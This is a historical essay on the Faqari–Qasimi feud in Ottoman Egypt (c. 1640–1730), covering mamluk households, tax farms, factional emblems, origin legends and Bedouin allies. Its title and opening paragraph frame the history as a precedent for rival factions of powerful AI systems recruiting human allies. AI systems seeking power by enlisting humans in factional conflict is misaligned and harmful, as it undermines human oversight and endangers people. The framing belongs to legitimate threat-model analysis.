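# The Faqari–Qasimi feud in Ottoman Egypt, its outside allies, and whether AI factions would recruit humans

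## Who held power in Ottoman Egypt

The Faqaris and the Qasimis were two political and military factions whose rivalry divided Egypt, then a province of the Ottoman Empire, from about 1640 to 1730. Many of their leaders came from households of mamluks, men bought as slaves, trained as soldiers and normally freed but kept in their masters' service. Each faction drew in Bedouin tribes, the governors whom the sultan sent from Istanbul and the regiments of the Ottoman garrison, and used them against the other. The feud can serve as a precedent in arguments about whether rival groups of powerful AI systems would each recruit human allies, so that the fighting ran between two mixed coalitions and not between humans and machines. The comparison depends on whom the Cairo factions enlisted and why those allies were useful, so this section begins with who held power in the province.

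### The province after 1517

Sultan Selim I took Egypt in 1517 from the Mamluk sultanate, which freed slave soldiers had ruled since 1250. He pardoned a number of the defeated mamluks who professed loyalty and gave some of them posts, and they kept buying young men from the Caucasus. The Ottomans set their own government over the mamluks, which Winter (1998), in *The Cambridge History of Egypt*, reconstructs largely from imperial decrees and a surviving budget.

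Egypt was the empire's largest province. In most provinces the Ottomans gave cavalrymen the revenue of a piece of land in return for military service. They never did so in Egypt because, according to Winter, they did not want to disturb the irrigation of the Nile valley, on which all the revenue depended. They kept a garrison of only about ten thousand men, paid it in cash and took the surplus. The yearly remittance to Istanbul was 16 million paras after the conquest, worth 400,000 gold coins, and rose to 20 million by the end of the sixteenth century. Egypt also sent grain and money every year to Mecca and Medina with the pilgrimage caravan. The sultan needed the cash, the grain and the caravan's safe arrival, so any local grandee who could deliver these had some hold on Istanbul.

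The governor, a pasha, commanded the army in Egypt, received the sultan's decrees and ran the administration through a council that met four times a week. Istanbul appointed him for a year at a time and usually renewed him for two or three. This weakened him, because he arrived with his own retinue among men who expected to outlast him. He also needed approval from the capital to enrol soldiers. From the late 1580s the garrison grew unruly, chiefly over pay, and in 1604 cavalrymen killed the governor Ibrahim Pasha. Five years later another governor, Muhammad Pasha, crushed a larger cavalry revolt with the help of the beys, who came out of it stronger. In 1631 the beys deposed a governor after he had one of them killed.

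Winter's view that the governors after 1609 were merely formal representatives of the sultan goes too far for the seventeenth century as a whole. Jane Hathaway's chapter on that period in the same volume describes a governor who reached Cairo in 1670 with 2,000 imperial troops and took supervision of the holy cities' endowments away from the beys.

The beys held the highest rank in the province below the governor. Elsewhere in the empire a bey governed a district, but in Egypt he received a salary and no territory, and waited to be appointed treasurer, commander of the pilgrimage, captain of a port, governor of a subprovince, or leader of the convoy that took the tribute overland to Istanbul. At any time, several beys had no post. The government meant to have twelve beys, but the budget of 1596–97 included salaries for forty-one. Muhammad Pasha cut the number back to twelve in 1609, and by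 the mid-seventeenth century it had reached forty again.

The garrison itself consisted of seven regiments:

- The Janissaries, the largest, were infantry who guarded Cairo and its Citadel.
- The Azeban, a smaller infantry corps, guarded the approaches to the Citadel and the seaports.
- The Müteferrika and the Çavuşan were small elite corps that served as the governor's guard.
- The Gönüllüyan ("volunteers"), the Tüfenkciyan ("riflemen") and the Çerakise ("Circassians") were cavalry. The Ottomans formed the last of these out of mamluks who had survived the conquest.

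Soldiers' ordinary pay was about six to twelve aqchas a day, an aqcha being a small silver coin. Winter says the two infantry corps were paid least and Hathaway says the three cavalry corps were, but they agree that the infantry prospered. The infantry were stationed in the capital and had other, often illegal, ways of making money. By the late seventeenth century the two infantry corps, the Janissaries and the Azeban, were the leading regiments, and Janissary officers were collecting customs duties at Egypt's ports just as the coffee trade from Yemen made those duties very lucrative.

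### Tax farms and the two great prizes

Those customs were tax farms, which gave the holder the right to collect a particular tax in return for a fixed payment to the treasury. A tax farm might cover a village, a whole subprovince, or an urban business. In the first decades after the conquest, salaried officials collected the taxes. By the seventeenth century the treasury was auctioning the right to collect them, and the winner kept the difference between what he paid and what he raised. Almost every significant office in Egypt, including the governorship, came to work this way.

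The change set beys and regimental officers against each other. In the older Ottoman system, cavalry commanders lived off land that Janissaries, who drew salaries, could not hold. In Egypt both groups were salaried, and when inflation hit the treasury in the late sixteenth century and salaries came late, both bid at the same auctions. A faction with allies in only one group was shut out of part of the province's income, which is one reason alliances between beys and soldiers were so valuable.

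Two offices mattered more than the rest. The first was the command of the pilgrimage. Its holder took the caravan to Mecca every year and had to fight off the Bedouin along the route or negotiate with them. The post stood near the top of the salary scale. In the late sixteenth century, beys in such positions drew upwards of 500,000 osmanis a year, compared with 200,000 for a bey without an assignment. The post also brought its holder close to a lucrative trade. Many Egyptian villages belonged to the pious foundations that fed the poor of Mecca and Medina, but part of the grain that travelled with the caravan was traded for coffee in Arabia instead. Ridvan Bey, the first great leader of the Faqaris, held the pilgrimage command from 1631 until he died in 1656, although Sultan Murad IV and several governors tried to remove him. He built a market quarter in Cairo that still stands, and he took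 a leading part in restoring the Kaʿba, the shrine at the centre of Mecca's great mosque, after a flood brought it down.

The other prize was the governorship of Jirja, a huge, grain-rich subprovince in Upper Egypt. It gave a bey a large income and a base of power well away from Cairo. Ridvan's ally ʿAli Bey governed Jirja until 1653, and for about two decades the two men held both prizes between them. The post could also make one man dangerous. Soon after Ridvan's death, Jirja's new governor, Mehmed Bey al-Faqari, rebelled, and the Ottoman governor of Egypt had to send an army against him.

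Chroniclers of the period often write that a particular grandee held the *riʾasa*, or headship. P. M. Holt, who first laid out the political history of the feud, took the word to mean a loose pre-eminence. Hathaway argues that it meant a specific set of posts and their revenues: the commands of the seven regiments, the pilgrimage command and the treasury. On her reading, a faction's strength at a given moment depended more or less on which of these posts its members occupied, and a man "held" the headship when he was the richest of the post-holders. This explains why the chroniclers could attribute the headship to one man, or to two or three at once.

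### How a grandee built a household

A bey or officer needed a household to win and keep such posts. A household consisted of a patron and his mamluks, hired soldiers, kin and clients. Both factions were made up of households, and most of the people named in the story of the feud were heads of households or their heirs.

A man built a household with income that usually came from an office or a tax farm. He bought mamluks, boys and young men from the Caucasus, and had them trained as soldiers whose first loyalty was to him. He also hired trained mercenaries who wanted a dependable living, and took on clients among the regular troops, to whom a rich patron offered some protection if their pay was late. Hathaway (2003), in *A Tale of Two Factions*, distinguishes two kinds of household by where they formed. One based in a mansion was called a "house" or, in Turkish, a "door". One that grew up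 inside a regimental barracks, and borrowed its structure from the ranks of the corps, was called by words meaning "side" or "group".

The next step was to place followers in office and to tie other powerful men to the household. One example is Hasan Agha Bilifya, a Faqari chief of the late seventeenth century. His fortune came from the tax farms of a group of villages in Upper Egypt that belonged to the holy cities' foundations, and he was named after one of them, Bilifya. He commanded the Gönüllüyan cavalry, and his daughter's husband, Ismail Bey, was treasurer of Egypt for many years. His client Mustafa al-Qazdağlı was *kâhya* of the Janissaries, the largest infantry corps. The *kâhya* was nominally the second officer of the corps, but by the eighteenth century he was its real commander. At the end of the seventeenth century these three men ran the province.

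A household could outlive its founder, split, or produce new households. Mustafa al-Qazdağlı started his own, and his successors used the same methods. *The politics of households in Ottoman Egypt* (Hathaway, 1997) traces their rise through the Janissary ranks and the alliances they made through marriage, commercial partnership and the patronage of palace eunuchs. By the 1720s such officers could raise their clients to the rank of bey. In the earliest case known to Hathaway (1995), in *The Military Household in Ottoman Egypt*, a Janissary *kâhya* did this in 1727 for a client whose post was Jirja.

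### Mamluks and others

The word "mamluk" alone misdescribes these groups, because their leaders had varied backgrounds. The groups included many mamluks, and several leaders had been slaves. Among these were Qansuh Bey, who challenged Ridvan in the 1640s, and Çerkes ("Circassian") Mehmed Bey, the last strong leader of the Qasimis. The treasurer Ismail Bey was probably another, judging by his ties to a fellow mamluk of the same master. But Ahmed Bey Bushnaq ("the Bosniak"), who led the Qasimis around 1660, seems to have come with a group of Bosnian beys whom Istanbul had trained and sent out. Mustafa al-Qazdağlı was probably an Anatolian mercenary or a soldier from the imperial capital. Çerkes Mehmed's great rival, Ismail Bey, son of ʿIvaz Bey, owed his position to his father.

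The rank and file were even more mixed. Around 1600, revolts and banditry in Anatolia displaced large numbers of armed men and landless peasants. Many came to Egypt, joined the garrison for the salary and traded on the side. Another wave came after the failed Ottoman siege of Vienna in 1683. Men from the Balkans came as mercenaries and as former conscripts of the *devshirme*, the levy of Christian boys for the sultan's service. One household could include these recruits alongside Circassians, Georgians, and Bedouin or Turcoman tribesmen.

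Egyptians and other Arabs also joined the army, against official policy, because the Ottomans in the sixteenth century could not find enough soldiers willing to serve in Yemen. One governor was ordered to send 500 men and could send only 220. Some Egyptians also bought mamluks of their own. When mutinous troops rioted through Cairo in 1589, they proclaimed, among other things, that Arabs would no longer be allowed to own white slaves.

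There are few figures for any single household. A muster roll of 1737–38 gives the birthplaces of seven followers of Mustafa al-Qazdağlı, five of whom came from Anatolia. The sample is small and the household's founder was Anatolian, so it can't be generalized to other households, but it does show that a leading Faqari household could have a core that was not Caucasian.

Historians have interpreted this mixture differently. Holt saw the Ottoman beys as successors to the great commanders of the Mamluk sultanate, and others saw the households in the same way. Hathaway argues that similar households were growing up all over the empire, starting with the sultan's own, and that Egypt's were a provincial version. In a review, Fay summarised her claim as being that the system was not even "neo-Mamluk". The membership of the households in the seventeenth century favours Hathaway's view, though she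 grants that the buying and training of mamluks flourished under the Ottomans. By the time the French invaded in 1798, Caucasian mamluks, above all Georgians, dominated the military elite. For the years of the feud, "mamluk-led" is a fair rough description of the two factions if it allows for chiefs who had never been slaves and followers of almost any origin.

### Outline of the feud

The early dates are the least secure. Most accounts of the factions come from eighteenth-century chronicles, and only two seventeenth-century narratives mention them.

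- **Early 1600s:** The factions probably take shape.
- **1631–56:** Ridvan Bey, a Faqari, holds the pilgrimage command.
- **1640s:** Open rivalry. Qansuh and Memi Beys, apparently Qasimis, challenge Ridvan and ʿAli Bey of Jirja and fail.
- **1660:** The Qasimis defeat the Faqaris and massacre prisoners. The Ottoman court then has the victor, Ahmed Bey Bushnaq, executed.
- **1690s:** Hasan Agha Bilifya and his two partners give the Faqaris the upper hand.
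- **1711:** Civil war. The Janissaries side with the Faqaris and the Azeban with the Qasimis, who come out stronger.
- **1720s:** The Qasimis split. Çerkes Mehmed allies with a Faqari chief, Dhu'l-Faqar Bey, who has Ismail son of ʿIvaz killed.
- **1730:** The Faqaris all but annihilate the Qasimis. The Qazdağlı household, which began among the Faqaris, soon eclipses what is left of the factions.

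## How two labels divided a whole society

A soldier in a Cairo household depended on his patron for his keep, pay and prospects. It is less obvious why he also called himself a Faqari or a Qasimi, since each faction included many households whose heads wanted the same offices. The reason matters for the comparison with AI, because these two factions admitted almost anyone, and a group that admits only its own kind cannot build a mixed coalition.

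### Household and faction

The chroniclers used different words for households and factions, as Hathaway points out in *A Tale of Two Factions*. Their words for a household referred to a building or to a gathering of people. They called the Faqaris and the Qasimis *fariq* or *farqa*, from an Arabic root meaning "to separate", and often used the dual form *farqatayn*, "the two factions". Other writers used *fariq* for the Muslims and the Crusaders at war, and today it is a word for a sports team. This evidence is only suggestive, since Hathaway concedes in a note that writers in Iraq and Iran in the tenth and eleventh centuries used *fariq* interchangeably with one of the household words.

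Households and factions differed more clearly in how they worked. A household had one patron, while a faction had many and sometimes no single leader. A man could join a faction only through a household, so the patron who bought, hired or protected him also gave him the Faqari or Qasimi label. Hathaway compares this to the difference between loyalty to a political candidate and loyalty to the candidate's party. A faction could also join households of quite different kinds. The Gediks, a household of Janissaries, cooperated with a household of beys led by Ismail Bey, son of ʿIvaz.

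Membership came through a patron, so people of any birth or language could join, and both factions were equally mixed. In the 1630s a Qasimi chief, Ridvan Bey Abu'l-Shawarib (not the Faqari pilgrimage commander of the same name), commissioned a family tree that traced his descent through a fourteenth-century Circassian sultan and the Prophet's tribe to Adam. Yet by about 1660 the leader of this proudly Circassian faction was Ahmed Bey Bushnaq, a Bosnian. Men from the Balkans and men from the Caucasus were often hostile to each other in the Ottoman elite of the time, and the Faqaris complained that Ahmed was an outsider when he received the pilgrimage command. A generation later his reputed nephew, Ibrahim Bey Abu Shanab, led the Qasimis together with the Circassian ʿIvaz Bey.

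### Banners and javelins

Both sides had members of so many origins that nobody could recognise a Faqari by his face or speech. The chronicler al-Qinali, who wrote around 1739, explains that the people of Cairo told the factions apart by their banners and javelins. The Faqaris had a white banner and javelins that ended in a knob, which he calls a pomegranate, while the Qasimis had a red banner and javelins with a metal plate. Attendants carried these javelins in front of the beys and officers in two great processions, one for the symbolic litter that went with the pilgrims to Mecca and one for the arrival of a new governor. The emblems were especially necessary there because both factions marched together.

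Al-Jabarti, who compiled his chronicle in the early nineteenth century, adds that the Faqaris wore white and preferred to eat white food with white utensils, and that the Qasimis did the same with red. Hathaway repeats this cautiously. The chroniclers differ over details. Ahmed Kâhya al-Damurdashi, writing about 1755, describes a plate on the javelins of both sides and a knob only on those of the Saʿd, the Faqaris' Bedouin allies.

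Marks like these work best when there are only two of them. Under the Mamluk sultanate several factions competed at once, each roughly one sultan's household and named after his title. The followers of al-Zahir Baybars, for example, were Zahiris. With so many factions, an emblem was hard to remember and of little use to an onlooker. With two, it showed him which side a man was on and who his enemies were. Hathaway traces the knob to the Ottoman horsetail standard and the metal plate to the standard of the Mamluk sultans, but she thinks that by the early eighteenth century both had lost any political meaning, so a Qasimi who carried the plate was not declaring sympathy for the old sultanate.

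Al-Qinali writes that soldiers, Bedouin and peasants all belonged to one side or the other, and Hathaway adds that artisans in Cairo and most other towns had to choose. But she also acknowledges that factional identity was less prominent in daily life, and that some townspeople may have felt it only during processions. Because the chroniclers wrote mainly about beys and officers, the claim that everyone belonged to a side is safer for beys and officers than for weavers or peasants.

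### The brothers who jousted before Sultan Selim

The best-known story about the origin of the factions comes from the chronicle that Ahmed Çelebi wrote around 1737. After Selim I had conquered Egypt, he asked whether any grandee had failed to greet him. His informants named Sudun, an old emir who had chained up his two sons, the finest horsemen of their time, to stop them from riding out against the Ottomans. Selim visited the old man, had the chains broken and asked to see the sons perform. Before the joust, Qasim told his brother Dhu'l-Faqar, "I'll be on the sultan's side, and you be on Egypt's side." Each picked about a hundred horsemen. Qasim then fought in earnest and wounded his brother lightly in the thigh. Dhu'l-Faqar chased him back towards the sultan's men, who attacked Dhu'l-Faqar, and Selim had to part them. He gave each brother a robe of honour, three districts and a salary.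 Ahmed Çelebi concludes that from that day the Faqaris leaned towards the people of Egypt and the Qasimis towards the sultanate.

The story is not a reliable guide to the factions' loyalties. The Ottoman government at first supported a Qasimi chief, Ahmed Bey Bushnaq, but later withdrew its support. If the emblems had kept their old meanings, the factions would also have been reversed, with the Ottoman standard on the Faqari side. Hathaway considers this version of the story openly favourable to the Faqaris, though she finds no such leaning in the rest of Ahmed Çelebi's chronicle. She also compares the story with other tales of quarrelling brothers, from Cain and Abel to the sons of the caliph Harun al-Rashid. Such tales present a political split as a family rift that no bargain can mend. Even if Sudun's sons never existed, the story may be good evidence of how people in the 1730s thought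 about the feud.

In a competing legend about the pair's quarrel, Dhu'l-Faqar Bey, the pilgrimage commander, and Qasim Bey, the treasurer, invite each other to a feast. Qasim has a magnificent hall, but Dhu'l-Faqar wins the contest by filling his house with mamluks. Al-Qinali sums this up in the proverb that the Faqari loves protégés and the Qasimi loves building. Real beys fought over both men's offices, and the legend's moral, that followers are worth more than property, was the working rule of household politics.

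### No third side

A grandee who wanted to stay out of the quarrel had no neutral label to adopt. The clearest case is ʿAbdurrahman Bey, who governed Jirja early in the eighteenth century. According to Hathaway, he would not stay loyal to either faction and claimed at various times to be a Faqari and a Qasimi. She says assassins killed him for it, citing al-Jabarti and an anonymous chronicle that ends in 1715.

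Hathaway gives ʿAbdurrahman's case a single sentence, so it needs careful handling. He used both labels, which made him useless as an ally to either side and a possible traitor to both. He also held one of the richest posts in Egypt, so a rival could have wanted him dead for other reasons. Even so, it is significant that the record attributes his death to his switching. A governor of Jirja commanded revenue and men far from Cairo, and both factions needed to know which side he would support with them.

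The same logic shaped how later Egyptians remembered the feud. Ismail al-Khashshab, a poet who wrote a short history for the French occupiers around 1800, called Çerkes Mehmed Bey a Faqari. Mehmed was a Qasimi, but he was the mortal enemy of another Qasimi, Ismail Bey, son of ʿIvaz. Hathaway argues that al-Khashshab must have reasoned that the enemy of a Qasimi had to be a Faqari. He relied on what his father and other scholars had told him, and they remembered quarrels only between the factions, not within them.

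Both factions had internal quarrels, and their members had other loyalties too. In the early eighteenth century ʿOsman Çavuş al-Qazdağlı, a Faqari and a Janissary officer, helped a fellow Janissary who was a Qasimi. Hathaway takes this as a sign that the two factions were already weakening and that their members were looking for another group to rely on.

### How an enemy in common bound recruits together

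Hathaway argues that the two labels held people together in Egypt as well as dividing them. A recruit from Bosnia, Georgia or eastern Anatolia arrived in a strange city, perhaps newly converted to Islam and still learning Turkish. His first tie was to the head of his household. The faction gave him something larger to belong to, with a colour, an emblem, a story and a standing enemy. Being a Faqari largely meant not being a Qasimi. This shared identity could unite men across differences of language, wealth and birthplace that a patron alone might not overcome, and it let households with conflicting interests fight side by side.

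Hathaway suggests that recruits learned all this from stories told in barracks, coffeehouses and the women's quarters of great houses. Al-Damurdashi's narrator says that some of his "brothers" had asked him about the deeds of the beys and officers. Several chronicles list the two factions at the end of a series of paired enemies. Husayni and Yazidi refer to the Prophet's grandson Husayn and the ruler whose army killed him. Hilali and Zughbi are tribes from a popular epic, and Baybarsi and Qalaʾuni refer to two sultans whom storytellers had turned into rivals. A newcomer could match these pairs with feuds he had heard about at home. Hathaway thinks al-Qinali attached some of the heroes to the wrong faction. If so, having two sides mattered more than who stood on which.

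There is little direct evidence for this schooling. Hathaway's best witness to how recruits absorbed such tales is Konstantin Mihalowicz, a Serb whom Ottoman forces captured in the fifteenth century and who served as a Janissary auxiliary. In his memoir, the Prophet's son-in-law ʿAli throws his sword into the sea. But Mihalowicz served well over a century before the feud began, and his memoir is not about Egypt. Hathaway herself presents the idea that recruits learned factional lore in Cairo's barracks as conjecture. Her argument also explains why two factions were useful better than why they arose. A label that helps newcomers settle may last for that reason even if nobody created it for that purpose.

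Comparison with other places gives Hathaway some support. Byzantine cities had Blues and Greens, medieval Tuscany had Guelphs and Ghibellines, and Iranian towns had Haydaris and Niʿmatis, who divided the neighbourhoods between them and staged fights with fists, sticks and stones. Hathaway concludes that two-faction systems suit large, loosely governed empires with mixed populations. Michel Tuchscherer, who reviewed her book in 2005, accepts that the Egyptian factions absorbed recruits of different origins into one ruling group, but he questions how alike the cases are. The old division between northern (Qays) and southern (Yemen) Arabs was almost entirely rural and tribal and lasted for many centuries. The other systems, in his view, were mainly urban, belonged to the elite and lasted little more than a century. The distinction is useful, but his dating fits Egypt better than Iran, where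 Hathaway follows the Haydaris and Niʿmatis from the sixteenth century to the nineteenth.

### A late and uneven record

Early sources on how the factions began are scarce. The origin stories come from chronicles of the 1730s and later, and al-Jabarti combined several of them in the early nineteenth century. *Al-Jabarti's Introduction to the History of Ottoman Egypt* (Holt 1962) sorts the legends in his compilation into three groups. Al-Jabarti's yearly entries begin only in 1688–89, and he covers the period between the Ottoman conquest and that date in an introduction. *The Beylicate in Ottoman Egypt during the Seventeenth Century* (Holt 1961) calls the three centuries of Ottoman rule one of the most obscure periods in the history of Muslim Egypt. Historians had a detailed chronicle of the conquest and al-Jabarti's account of the eighteenth century, but the feud took shape between those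 periods.

Doss (1996), in *Military Chronicles of 17th Century Egypt as an Aspect of Popular Culture*, dates a group of the main chronicles to the second half of the seventeenth century. Hathaway dates the closely related texts by al-Qinali and al-Damurdashi to about 1739 and 1755, and al-Qinali's narrative runs to 1739. The later dates therefore seem right for the surviving texts, though soldiers may have told some of the stories earlier.

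Two seventeenth-century narratives name factions. Yusuf al-Shirbini's satire on peasant life mentions the Bedouin blocs, and the *Book of Travels* by the Ottoman traveller Evliya Çelebi describes factional battles in Cairo as routine by the 1670s or 1680s. The Faqaris and Qasimis do not appear in the central Ottoman archives until the 1720s, when the system had only a few years left. Hathaway suggests that the factions were still forming before then and took decades to seem eternal. Alternatively, people in the seventeenth century may have seen only a handful of quarrelling beys, whom writers of the 1730s recast as two solid blocs. There were open conflicts in the 1640s and 1660, but it is uncertain how many people then thought of themselves as Faqari or Qasimi.

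### Where the factions came from

Historians before Hathaway mostly gave one of two explanations. One, in Holt's encyclopaedia article on the Mamluks, was that the feud was "the old pattern of Mamluk factionalism", which had survived the Ottoman conquest. Hathaway agrees that Ottoman households recruited, split and multiplied much as the sultanate's factions had done. This inheritance explains the households well, but not why there were exactly two blocs, why they drew in Bedouin and townspeople, or why they lasted for about a century. Hathaway points to similar pairs in other Ottoman provinces, such as the local and imperial Janissaries of Damascus. Damascus had also belonged to the Mamluk sultanate, so its pair is weak evidence against the Mamluk explanation. Iran is better evidence, because it produced the Haydaris and Niʿmatis although the Mamluks never ruled it.

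The other explanation is that the factions were named after two real founders, Qasim and Dhu'l-Faqar, as the legends claim. In his 1961 article Holt identified a powerful and long-lived Qasim Bey but no convincing Dhu'l-Faqar Bey. In 1962 he guessed that admirers had given the name as an honorific to Ridvan Bey, the Faqari pilgrimage commander. The historian Doris Behrens-Abouseif later proposed an obscure earlier Dhu'l-Faqar, and suggested that the joust was based on real equestrian contests that Selim had sponsored. Hathaway objects that this search relies on the myths' own assumptions. Apart from the myths, nothing requires that there were two founders, or that the factions were named after them.

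She agrees that the Qasimis began with Qasim Bey and his mamluks, one of whom, Qansuh, went to Yemen as governor in 1629 with a large following of slave soldiers. In her view, however, the Faqaris took their name not from a founder but from Dhu'l-Faqar, the double-bladed sword of ʿAli, the Prophet's son-in-law. Ottoman troops carried the sword's image on their flags. ʿAli Bey, the governor of Jirja and ally of Ridvan Bey, bore such a banner and, on this reading, was comparing himself to his namesake. The two groups would then have formed separately and become opposites only when they fought over the pilgrimage command and Jirja in the 1640s.

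A few words in Evliya's travels lend this some support. He calls the factions *Kasımlı* and *Zülfikarlı*, the second from the sword's Turkish name, and writes that they become enemies every so often, as if they had not always been. Arabic chroniclers shortened the name to *Faqari*, from a word for the spine, which suggests that they had forgotten the sword. But a founder called Dhu'l-Faqar would also explain the name *Zülfikarlı*, so Evliya's spelling cannot settle whether the faction was named after the sword.

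Tuschscherer finds the explanation of the two names convincing and "probably definitive", along with Hathaway's account of how the factions emerged between the 1620s and 1641. He also agrees that the factions did not continue the Mamluk regime. But he doubts the Yemeni origins she proposes for three Bedouin tribes. He thinks it hard to maintain that the Zaydiyya, a tribe in Lower Egypt in the later seventeenth century, descended from Zaydi Shiʿites who left Yemen with the retreating Ottomans in 1635. He finds the Yemeni ancestry she gives the Haram laboured. The Saʿd disappear from Egyptian sources between the late fifteenth century and the seventeenth, and Hathaway places them in southern Arabia in the meantime largely because a tribe of that name lived there. Neither the names of the factions nor the way they absorbed recruits depends on where these tribes came from.

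## Bedouin allies: Saʿd and Haram

Bedouin joined the factions as whole tribes and kept their own chiefs, land and enemies, whereas a mamluk or mercenary became a Faqari or a Qasimi by entering a patron's household. In the chronicles of the 1730s and later, the Bedouin form two blocs, the Saʿd, who side with the Faqaris, and the Haram, who side with the Qasimis. They were allies in a stricter sense than household soldiers, because no patron had bought or trained them and none could dismiss them. The beys still needed them, because the tribes dominated much of the countryside from which the beys drew their income.

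### Tribes, shaykhs and taxes

Many of the people whom historians call Bedouin were not nomads. Rapoport (2022), in *The Rise of Provincial Arab Ruling Families in Mamluk Egypt, 1350–1517*, notes that fifteenth-century writers mostly called them *ʿarab* or *ʿurban* and almost never used the ordinary word for desert nomads. He argues that their leading families came from the peasantry, as heads of armed village clans. Other groups did move. Winter (1992), in *Egyptian Society Under Ottoman Rule, 1517–1798*, reports that people from the uplands of Cyrenaica, in what is now Libya, came to the western Delta every year to farm and paid the regular land tax. Each of these groups claimed common descent and had a chief, or shaykh.

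Governments found the shaykhs useful because the shaykhs could make villages pay taxes. Around 1350 a man known as al-Ahdab ("the hunchback") led a revolt in Upper Egypt. The sultans then assigned the taxes of particular villages to particular soldiers. When a soldier could not get his money, he asked al-Ahdab to write to the village, and the village paid. The sultan's army defeated al-Ahdab in 1354, and the government then made him its tax collector in the same region. The Ottomans kept this policy. Their law code of 1525 gave the great shaykhs the same powers as the officers who governed subprovinces. A shaykh collected taxes as a tax farmer, kept order, and looked after the canals and dams.

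Mamluks and tribes were often hostile to each other. In 1252–53, just after the mamluks seized power, the leader of a rising raised 12,000 horsemen, scorned the rule of Turkish slaves and called the Arab tribes the true owners of the land (Rapoport 2004). In 1517 a shaykh of the western Delta, Hasan ibn Marʿi, betrayed the last Mamluk sultan to the Ottomans. Two years later a mamluk official invited Hasan and his brother to a party, got them drunk and had them killed. Given this history, the alliances of the seventeenth century must have depended on what each party could offer the other.

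Tax farms were the main link between the factions and their Bedouin allies. A bey or officer who won one at auction usually lived in Cairo or another large town and sent an agent to collect the taxes. The agent had to come to terms with the local tribe or subdue it by force. Hathaway reasons that the tribe allied with the tax farmer therefore dominated the area, and might run the tax farm for him. If a bey from the other faction wanted the same tax farm, his tribal allies wanted the same land, so the beys' rivalry in Cairo led the tribes to fight in the countryside.

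### Where the two blocs lived

The chroniclers write *Nisf Saʿd* and *Nisf Haram*, using the Arabic word for "half". Hathaway compares the biblical half-tribe of Manasseh, which kept its name after the tribe had settled on both sides of the Jordan, and infers that the other halves of the Saʿd and the Haram lived elsewhere, most likely in Yemen. But "half" would fit equally well if people thought of Egypt as split in two.

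Each bloc was a loose collection of tribes and clans. The Haram were strongest in the Delta, where at various times they dominated Sharqiyya in the east, Buhayra in the west, and Mansura. Their leading clan was the Banu Baqar ("Banu" means "sons of"). The Saʿd held Qalyubiyya, directly north of Cairo, which put them on the Nile between the capital and the sea. Hathaway infers that they also held al-Bahnasa in Upper Egypt, because the Faqari chief Hasan Agha Bilifya had his tax farms there and al-Damurdashi calls him "shaykh" of the Saʿd. She cites no report of the Saʿd in al-Bahnasa itself.

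This regional division was incomplete. Al-Damurdashi writes that all the Bedouin of Buhayra belonged to the Haram, but Winter finds that several North African tribes settled there in the seventeenth century. Late in that century the Banu Wafi, another North African tribe, were causing trouble in both Buhayra and al-Bahnasa.

### What the tribes gave

Tribes could supply cavalry at short notice. Arab horsemen helped Ridvan Bey and ʿAli Bey of Jirja, the two Faqari leaders, defeat their Qasimi rivals in 1647. They were less useful against artillery. The rebels of 1523 and 1524 had many Bedouin with them, but the Bedouin left the field when government troops fired cannon. The judge al-Diyarbakri, who lived in Cairo at the time, reports a saying there that Arabs fought well only for their living and their families' honour, and otherwise waited to see who won and then plundered the loser.

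Control of the roads mattered most to the bey who commanded the pilgrimage. The government paid tribes to guard stretches of the route and check the wells, and Bedouin camels carried the yearly grain for Mecca and Medina. A tribe with a grievance could wreck the journey, as happened in the early 1690s to Ibrahim Bey Abu Shanab, the Qasimi leader. Doss translates two versions of the story from manuscripts of the same chronicle. The governor had sent two beys to make a group of Bedouin carry the grain. The beys arrived before sunrise, the Bedouin mistook them for enemies, and men died on both sides. The soldiers then looted the Bedouin's homes and drove off their camels. In revenge, the Bedouin ambushed Ibrahim's caravan on its way back from Mecca, killing soldiers and robbing pilgrims.

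One of the two manuscripts adds a rumour that the Faqaris had arranged the ambush because the Qasimis held both the pilgrimage command and the treasury. The writer rejects this and blames the quarrel over the camels, but people in Cairo evidently thought it plausible that a faction would set Bedouin on its rival's caravan.

Tribes also sheltered defeated men. The English traveller Richard Pococke wrote in the 1730s that the great shaykhs of Upper Egypt often had many "Turks" in their service who had fled Cairo after their side lost. The best-documented case predates the factions. In 1524 a rebel governor, Ahmed Pasha, fled to Ahmad ibn Baqar, the shaykh of Sharqiyya and a member of the leading Haram clan. When the loyal commander warned him that he was sheltering a rebel, Ibn Baqar answered that hospitality forbade him to hand over a guest, but that the commander was welcome to come and get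 him. Troops caught Ahmed Pasha after thirteen days, and the grand vizier, who arrived the following year, had Ibn Baqar hanged.

### What the tribes received

The grants of tax farms and offices to named shaykhs date mostly from the sixteenth century, and the Ottoman government made them. In 1573 a shaykh named Sulayman, of the Banu Baghdad clan, travelled to Istanbul and accused the shaykhs in charge of Minufiyya, in the Delta, of embezzling fifty purses of tax money. (A purse held 25,000 paras.) He promised to recover the sum or pay it himself, and the sultan put him in charge. About two years later he vanished one night, still in debt, and officials seized 19,084 gold coins' worth of his property. Another shaykh, ʿIsa ibn Ismaʿil of Buhayra, commanded the pilgrimage in 1555–56 and again from 1562 to 1565. The Mamluk sultans had reserved that office for their highest commanders.

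By the time of the feud, beys held the pilgrimage command and bid for the large tax farms themselves. A faction could still offer a tribe free access to the villages under its members' tax farms and military support against other tribes. The value of such support was already clear to Mustafa ʿAli, an Ottoman historian who described Egypt in 1599. He explained that some ten thousand soldiers could hold the country only because the tribes hated each other. Some tribes submitted to the ruler and used his backing to defeat their enemies.

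Beys gave the same kind of help in a fight over Giza, just west of Cairo. In about 1727 Çerkes Mehmed Bey, the Qasimi leader, was at war with the Faqari chief Dhu'l-Faqar Bey. The Zayidiyya, a tribe of the Haram bloc, sided with Çerkes Mehmed and tried to seize Giza from an official loyal to Dhu'l-Faqar. Dhu'l-Faqar obtained an order from the Ottoman governor to kill the whole tribe except children of five and under. He attacked with artillery and, with the Saʿd, drove out the Zayidiyya, who rode south to join Çerkes Mehmed at Jirja. Dhu'l-Faqar kept Giza, and the Saʿd no longer had a rival tribe close to their own land.

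### The Hawwara of Upper Egypt

The Hawwara, a Berber people, had moved from Algeria through Libya to the Nile over about a thousand years. Hathaway dates their establishment in Upper Egypt to no later than the late fourteenth century, and in Jirja to no later than the fifteenth. Winter dates their arrival to the sixteenth century, but this is too late, since Rapoport describes their rise in Upper Egypt under the Mamluk sultans.

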